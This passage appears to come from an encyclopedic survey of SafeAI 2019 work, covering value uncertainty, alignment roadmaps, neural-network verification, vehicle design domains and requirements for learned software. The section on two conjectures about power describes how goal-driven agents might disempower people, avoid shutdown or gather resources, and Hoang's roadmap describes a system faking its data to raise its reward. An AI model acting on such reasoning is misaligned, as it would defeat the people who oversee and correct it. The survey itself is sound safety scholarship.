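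A system with an uncertain objective also needs a rule for acting. For partial orders, Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, treating the options as equally good, searching for a clearly better one, and doing research to break the tie. He concedes that none is ideal. One objection, made in a commentary on the blog sicpers.info, is that this leads back to the trolley problem, where someone has to decide even though nobody can say which outcome is better.

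Probabilities give a system more information, but they don't remove the difficulty. In the three-ranking example, *a* is better than *b*, *b* is better than *c*, and *c* is better than *a*, each with a probability of two thirds. If a system picked the option more likely to be better in each pair, its choices would form a cycle, a pattern known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox. One of Eckersley's rules avoids this when all three options are available. The system takes the option most likely to be best only if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise asks a person. Here each option is best with a probability of one third, so the system would ask. That could work in a hospital but may be too slow for a weapon with only seconds to act.

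Eckersley accepts that any rule will sometimes violate a constraint, if only through inaction. He argues that a system choosing at random among well-supported actions will at least not favour the same aim every time. He compares this to how wise and cautious people react to hard dilemmas.

Some philosophers would reject the need for uncertainty. Michael Huemer defended the Repugnant Conclusion in 2008, and Eckersley replies that there is no consensus. That reply became weaker in 2021, when Stéphane Zuber and 28 other philosophers and economists jointly stated that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to make a theory inadequate. They did not all accept the conclusion, so a designer who wrote it into a medical system would still be taking sides in an open dispute.

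*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists Eckersley's result as proven and classes it as a limit that comes from trade-offs. The paper's best-known example of such a limit is Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can combine people's rankings while meeting a few reasonable requirements. Eckersley puts less weight on Arrow's theorem because he thinks some of its assumptions may not apply to AI systems. He worries that there may be no satisfactory trade-off, however much a system knows about people's preferences.

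### Two conjectures about power

Eckersley ends with two conjectures about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same intermediate steps useful, including steps that take power away from people.

Eckersley's totalitarian convergence conjecture is that powerful agents with mathematically certain, open-ended and always increasing objectives will try to disable or disempower other agents "in all or almost all cases". These other agents are likely to get in the way of almost any very specific goal, so removing their ability to act may be rational. He compares this with totalitarian politics, which he thinks has often rested on moral certainty.

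According to the pluralistic non-convergence conjecture, powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do this unless the others are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives. This exception could be broad, because people who can switch a system off threaten nearly everything it might turn out to value. Money and computing power are also useful for most goals, so an agent that doesn't know which goal is right still has a reason to collect them.

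Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep many options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. This supports the general idea of instrumental convergence but does not prove Eckersley's conjecture, which is about nearly all open-ended objectives and about disempowering others.

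### Other proposals for aligning a system

Lê Nguyên Hoang of the Swiss university EPFL looked at the whole process of giving a system acceptable goals, from gathering data to taking action. Hoang (2018), in *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment*, divides it among five components and gives each a person's name:

| Component | Task | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Erin | Collect data about the world | Fake or hacked data; privacy |
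| Dave | Infer the likely states of the world | Biased data, some of it planted on purpose |
| Charlie | Score how desirable those states are | People disagree and often reason badly |
| Bob | Turn the scores into rewards | Cheating must not pay |
| Alice | Act so as to maximise the rewards | Harmful actions |

If the reward depended only on the desirability score, Alice could raise it by feeding Erin false data about a perfect world. Hoang therefore wants the reward to rise also with the reliability of the data and inferences, which would give Alice an incentive to keep the other components accurate. He leaves open how to calculate such a reward. He also suggests running many copies of each component and combining their outputs with something like a median, so that a few hacked copies could not take control.

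Hoang suggests computing the desirability score by majority judgment, a voting method in which everyone scores each outcome and the group adopts a chosen point in the distribution of scores, usually the median. To protect minorities, designers could use the 10th percentile instead, so that an outcome would score badly if more than 10 percent of people thought it bad. Hoang would apply this method to the preferences people would have if they were better informed and had thought for longer, and he cites Eckersley for describing such preferences as probabilities.

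The two proposals are less compatible at the end of the chain, where Alice maximises a single expected reward. This amounts to a complete ranking, so it removes the doubt and disagreement that the earlier components recorded, and Arrhenius's theorem applies again. Hoang warns that his roadmap is full of gaps and "false good ideas". The roadmap has no algorithm or experiment to test, and is mainly useful as a list of problems that researchers could take up separately.

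In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) look for values in biology and propose two approaches. One is to build realistic simulations of simple animals in virtual bodies, starting with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and moving on to the fruit fly, with about 100,000, and the zebrafish, with about ten million. AI researchers could then alter these simulated nervous systems without having to keep them biologically realistic.

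Sarma and colleagues suggest that human values have three layers: reward systems that all mammals share, such as care, fear, play and rage; human elaborations of these, such as gift-giving; and the products of thousands of years of deliberation and culture. An AI system that started with this knowledge might need fewer examples to learn what people want, and so make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

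Safety tests for simulated animals would combine the two lines of work. For example, addiction resembles reward hacking, so researchers could compare how prone different species are to addiction or add a module that reduces it. Sarma and colleagues' position paper reports no experiments. They accept that many findings in psychology and biology may not replicate, and they set up a project to collect studies worth repeating. A harder problem is that the shared motives include rage and fear, so knowing what motivates people does not settle which motives a machine should serve.

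The worm has remained useful to researchers in this area. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites a 2023 *Nature* atlas of how signals spread through the worm's nervous system.

Francesca Rossi's keynote was on "ethically bounded" AI, which she and Nicholas Mattei described in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, a paper for the same AAAI conference. They observe that a useful system needs some freedom to decide how to reach a goal. Ethical principles should limit that freedom, and within those limits the system can follow its users' preferences. Rossi and Mattei favour a modular design, in which developers could write the limits as rules and learn the preferences from data, or the other way round. Rossi also worked on how to measure distances between preferences, which would help a system tell when a user's preferences are too far from an ethical priority. dblp lists a paper by her and three colleagues,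 *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, at the sister workshop in Macao that August.

Setting limits requires less of designers than producing a complete ranking, because designers only have to specify what is not allowed. Eckersley's problem recurs when every available option violates some limit.

### Can a neural network reach a bad state?

Once someone has defined a limit, engineers can try to prove that a system stays within it. *Temporally Extended Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, a poster by Amortila, Bellemare and colleagues, addressed one part of this problem, which is how to tell when an agent can safely treat two similar-looking situations as the same. Their measure accounts for how far the situations could diverge later and puts an upper limit on the error from merging them, though a tiny change in the probabilities can make the measure jump. Amortila (2019) developed the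 measure further in his master's thesis.

Alessio Lomuscio's invited talk was about whether an agent run by a neural network can ever reach a bad state. It shared its title with a paper from his group, *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, in which Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) point out that earlier tools checked a network's output on its own. In use, the output changes the surroundings, which change the network's next input, so an action that looks harmless can lead to trouble several steps later.

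Their method turns the question into a set of linear constraints. The networks are made of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For each unit, a variable that is either 0 or 1 records which case applies, and within each case the calculation is linear. They encode the environment the same way, combine one copy of these constraints for each time step, and add the starting conditions and the bad state. A standard solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution describes a run that ends in the bad state, and if there is none, the system cannot reach that state in that number of steps.

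Akintunde and colleagues tested this on a network trained to hold a pendulum upright. They found a case in which the pendulum was falling to the left and the network pushed it further left. A mirror-image check on the right found no such fault. Ordinary testing could easily have missed a flaw that appeared on only one side. The starting angle they report, −0.049 radians, lies outside the range they say they searched, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

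Checking time rises quickly with the number of steps. Checking one step took 0.06 seconds and checking eight took between 77 and 150 seconds, although eight steps cover only 0.4 seconds of the pendulum's motion. Akintunde and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also had to approximate the pendulum's physics with another neural network, so the verification applies to the approximation, whose errors matter more as the steps add up. The bad state must also be written as linear constraints, which is easy for an angle, but no one can do it for the values Eckersley discusses.

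Verification has improved much since then, but Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, write that it "remains an open problem". The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on each layer's output for a whole range of inputs at once. If the limits are too loose to give an answer, it splits the problem into smaller parts. It works on many kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind chatbots. The benchmarks included VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 that is far smaller than current language models. For larger networks, one competing team used a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

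Solving a typical problem in the competition also shows only whether a classifier keeps its answer for one particular image under any change up to a certain size, so proofs for a hundred images don't cover the next one. The organisers of VNN-COMP also found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine's hardware but not on another's, so they published two sets of results. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) invited entries for a seventh competition, in Lisbon in July 2026.

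Lomuscio's talk was about systems controlled by a network, which have a separate annual competition. It had 12 benchmark problems in both 2025 and 2026, and five tools took part in 2025 and four in 2026. One of the 2025 problems was still a single pendulum.

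## Surveys, checklists and engineering requirements

Engineers can prove that a system never reaches a bad state only if someone has described that state. Several SafeAI 2019 papers were about such descriptions, covering the features of AI systems that affect safety, the situations a self-driving car has to handle, and the requirements for software that learns from data.

### A survey of characteristics that affect safety

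In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues respond to a growing concern that much AI safety research assumes the system is a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards. The assumed agent takes turns with its environment, learns through small adjustments to its numerical parameters, finishes learning before release and tries to maximise a utility function. Researchers often assumed that other systems would have similar problems. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted to make that assumption testable and to show developers which design choices could avoid a risk altogether.

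They begin with characteristics that researchers already knew, or strongly suspected, to matter for safety:

- Some are internal to the system: whether people can interpret its goals and behaviour, how long it runs without a reset, whether it has a model of itself, and whether it tends to modify itself.
- Others concern the environment's effect on the system: whether it adapts to feedback, whether it can alter its own code, rewards or input and output channels, and whether an operator can stop or correct it.
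- The rest concern the system's effect on the environment: whether it can act physically, and whether people rely on it to prevent harm, for example in an energy grid.

Many of these involve a trade-off. A system that runs for a long time can detect slow patterns, but it also has more time to drift from its specification.

The other half of the survey is more exploratory. It draws on machine learning, safety engineering and cybernetics (the study of control and feedback) to describe eight wider types of characteristic:

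| Type | What it covers | Example of a safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Whether and when information flows in and out | A system that takes no input can still influence people who read its output |
| Computation | What the system can calculate | A planner enters an endless loop and demands more and more resources |
| Integration | Dependence on energy, data, people and other systems | A system loses the GPS signal it needs |
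| Anticipation | Models of the world, the system's own body, other agents and itself | A robot fails to predict the effect of moving a heavy arm |
| Supervision | How people check and correct the system | Feedback shows that an answer is wrong but not what would be right |
| Modification | How people, or the system itself, can change it | A late change makes earlier tests worthless |
| Motivation | Which goals the system has and how it pursues them | Reward hacking |
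| Achievement | Whether the system does the task people wanted | A measure of success is too narrow |

A personal assistant that keeps learning after release changes even though its learning algorithm stays the same, so after a month people may be using a system that nobody has tested. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that banning learning outside the laboratory would rule out many useful applications. They suggest that some adaptive systems may need a limited life or an occasional reset.

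The assistant also needs a model of its user to predict what they want, and the same model could help it manipulate them. The user wants help, but the company wants revenue and may build that aim into the product in ways the user can't see. A developer who considered only agents that stop learning before release would miss the first of these problems and might miss the others.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do not claim that their list is exhaustive. They say it doesn't fully cover performance, autonomy and generality, although the workshop had called for papers on how capability and generality affect safety. Two of the workshop's organisers co-wrote the survey, so its best paper nomination is a less independent sign of its quality. A 2020 paper, *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, mapped AI techniques to safety issues, which the survey had left to future research.

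### A checklist for automated vehicles

*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019), by Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Frank Fratrik of the company Edge Case Research, lists what developers should consider when they validate an automated vehicle. Engineers can trace each requirement for ordinary software to a test, but a machine learning system gets its behaviour from training data. Developers therefore need to at least make sure that their data and tests cover all relevant conditions.

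To keep this manageable, developers limit the vehicle to an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions (roads, weather, traffic, rules) in which it is designed to work. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had described ODDs by road type, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". Koopman and Fratrik had found in their own projects that the "other" constraints could make a very long list. They divide the whole problem into four parts:

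- The ODD itself includes terrain, weather, local customs, communications and the freshness of maps. Their examples include blue stop signs, horizontal traffic lights and temporary rules for a hurricane evacuation.
- Objects and events include funeral processions, farm animals, a civilian directing traffic and an attempted carjacking. The vehicle should not mistake a bouncing drink can for an obstacle, or overlook a stationary car.
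- Manoeuvres include turns and lane changes, but Koopman and Fratrik add other modes of operation, such as refuelling, going through a car wash and keeping emergency crews safe after a crash.
- Fault management covers burst tyres, out-of-date maps, smashed insects on a sensor and the effects of an unusual load, such as a half-full tank of liquid. Without a driver, the vehicle has to deal with faults that a person would otherwise have noticed.

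Developers must either make sure that the vehicle can handle each combination of items from the four lists or exclude that combination from its intended use. Twenty items in each list would give 160,000 combinations. Developers can't ignore the unlikely ones, because some vehicle in a large fleet will often encounter one. If they exclude a combination, the vehicle still has to recognise it when it occurs.

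Geofencing, which restricts a car to a mapped area, therefore leaves most of the problem unsolved. It removes some items, since a car that stays in one city may never encounter a blue stop sign. But the city still has ice, glare, children, street festivals and drivers who break the rules, and mud can cover a sensor on any street. The map also goes out of date, and some vehicle has to be the first to detect a water-filled pothole or a fallen power line.

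Koopman and Fratrik call their list "almost certainly incomplete". They add that a vehicle could handle every item correctly and still be unsafe, because conditions that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

A checklist still helps a team find gaps in its test plan, such as a failure to consider funeral processions. It also gives engineers and regulators a shared vocabulary. But it can't show that the plan is complete, because a hazard nobody has thought of will be missing from both. Ticking every item also doesn't show that the risk is lower. Koopman and Fratrik did not measure whether teams that used their list built safer vehicles, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did not test their survey on developers.

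### Operational design domains since 2019

Richard Hawkins of the University of York included Koopman and Fratrik's ODD factors in his guidance for the car industry, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*. He thought their coverage of infrastructure and communications stood out, but warned that no published list of this kind is guaranteed to be complete. A very detailed ODD can also become unmanageable, so he suggested that developers start with a coarse description and add detail where it affects the vehicle.

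Koopman later worked with Underwriters Laboratories, a US standards organisation, on UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes the 281-page document, which came out in April 2020. It covers the quality of the developer's safety case, the structured document that sets out a system's assurance, and does not prescribe particular technology or tests. According to the text sold by ANSI, the US standards institute, the requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, much as Koopman and Fratrik had said of their list.

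ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) provides a standard hierarchy and format for ODDs that both people and machines can read. Regulators have not settled on a common format. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. The January draft required manufacturers to describe a system's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). But in May the UN working group still listed a taxonomy for these descriptions among the topics the first version did not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle rules. Two manufacturers could therefore describe the same conditions in different terms.

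Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, point out that an ODD specifies where a vehicle may drive but not what it must be able to do there. They list 21 behaviours for highways, cities and hubs where vehicles queue and dock. Each needs a context and a measurable standard, such as changing lanes in rain at 105 kilometres an hour with a two-second gap. Koopman and Fratrik had also listed manoeuvres, but did not specify how well a vehicle must perform them.

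Ryan and McDermid's more basic objection, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, is that people describe driving conditions in terms such as fog, rain and road layout, but a neural network processes arrays of numbers. It may cope well with conditions that people find difficult and fail in ones that look easy. In their example, an image recognition system labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

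A more detailed ODD might fix a few such failures but give developers false confidence about the rest. Ryan and McDermid would rather probe the trained network to find out where it works, then design safeguards for where it doesn't. They are unsure how feasible this is, but their objection is serious because a car can meet every condition listed in its ODD and still misclassify what is in front of it.

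### Requirements for software that learns

In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore (2019) considered what an engineer should check when nobody has specified a program's behaviour in detail. Both worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

In conventional safety-related software, engineers start with requirements for the whole system. From these they derive high-level requirements, which specify what the software must do, and then low-level requirements, which specify how to implement it. Reviewers can check each level against the one above. Machine learning has no equivalent of low-level requirements for the trained system's behaviour. Banks and Ashmore remark that if engineers could specify the exact behaviour, machine learning would arguably be the wrong choice for a safety-related application.

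Banks and Ashmore propose treating the training data as the low-level requirements, because the data largely determine how the system behaves. DO-178C, a key software safety document for aircraft, sets out seven properties that low-level requirements should have. Banks and Ashmore turn these into nine properties of training data.

Their fictional example is a drone that must detect when it has landed on an unprepared strip, where the usual wheel switch isn't feasible. A neural network uses acceleration, height and airspeed to classify the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. Real landings are expensive to record, so engineers use a generative model to produce more data.

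| What the data should do | How this applies to the drone |
|---|---|
| Reflect the high-level requirements | Engineers must understand both the drone and the generative model to judge artificial landings |
| Avoid bias | Recordings may cover only some weather conditions, and the generative model can amplify the imbalance |
| Be sufficient | If some conditions are rare in the data, operators may have to restrict flights until they have more |
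| Be correct in form and meaning | Artificial data should match real distributions, and engineers should check for data poisoning |
| Cover abnormal conditions | The altimeter may read 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing |
| Be consistent | A very smooth landing in the wet may produce readings like those of a drone in flight |
| Conform to standards, suit the computer on board and be verifiable (three properties) | Much the same as for conventional software |

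The table doesn't specify how much is enough. Banks and Ashmore think it is reasonable to prepare for one of the four inputs failing, but not for three failing at once. If a smooth landing really does look like flight in the sensor data, more data of the same kind won't help, and the drone may need another sensor. They also recommend tools for detecting poisoning, and the workshop's best paper presented one that uses activation clustering.

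Banks and Ashmore argue that their nine properties are necessary because together they cover all seven of the traditional ones. This doesn't follow, because by their own mapping one could drop the check for bias and still cover all seven. Two other checks correspond to the same traditional property. There are other good reasons to check for bias. The method also covers only the data and leaves out the final step, in which a network can learn something unintended even from good data.

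The problem was still open in 2025. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, write that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not apply well to machine learning. Developers now have more standards to work with, however. Shinde and colleagues cite ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI components in road vehicles. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) calls older car standards insufficient for higher levels of automation and supplements them with two newer ones. These standards help developers organise a safety case, but developers still have to find convincing evidence about each learned component.

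### Accountability, principles, standards and explanations

Four other SafeAI papers dealt with how people judge AI systems and hold someone responsible for them. Auernhammer, Tavakoli Kolagari and Zoppelt presented *Attacks on Machine Learning: Lurking Danger for Accountability* in the session on adversarial machine learning. The other three were posters, including one by Rudzicz, Paprica and Janczarski on international standards for evaluating machine learning and one by Zeng, Lu and Huangfu on linking AI principles.

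Sokol and Flach's poster was about the opportunities and challenges of counterfactual explanations for AI safety. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led a system to give a different result. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the system would have approved the loan if their income had been slightly higher.

### Assured Autonomy

Sandeep Neema's keynote was on Assured Autonomy, the DARPA programme he managed. In *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing from early in the programme, Neema (2017) had explained why testing alone would not be enough. Citing a RAND report on driving, he said testing would require 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

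The programme aimed for continual assurance of vehicles and other machines with learned components, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). Researchers would develop mathematical methods to check a system during design and would keep checking it in operation. Banks and Ashmore's method, by contrast, applies before a system enters service.

In the first phase, which included 18 months of research, teams tried their tools on vehicles for air, land and sea:

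- A small test aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and went round it. When its camera feed was noisy or obscured, it stopped until it could safely continue.
- HRL Laboratories worked on a military off-road vehicle. Its team combined computer-checked safety proofs with a monitor that measured how far the real system departed from the mathematical model.
- An underwater vehicle inspected a structure on the seafloor without having seen a map of the area.

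Proofs like those in Lomuscio's talk hold only as long as the model matches reality, a weakness that the monitor on the off-road vehicle addresses. DARPA describes these trials as successes but gives no failure rates, so they show that the methods can work on a few platforms but not how much they reduce risk. Neema said the tools needed more work before real-world use, including better coverage of hazards and more robustness to changes in the environment.
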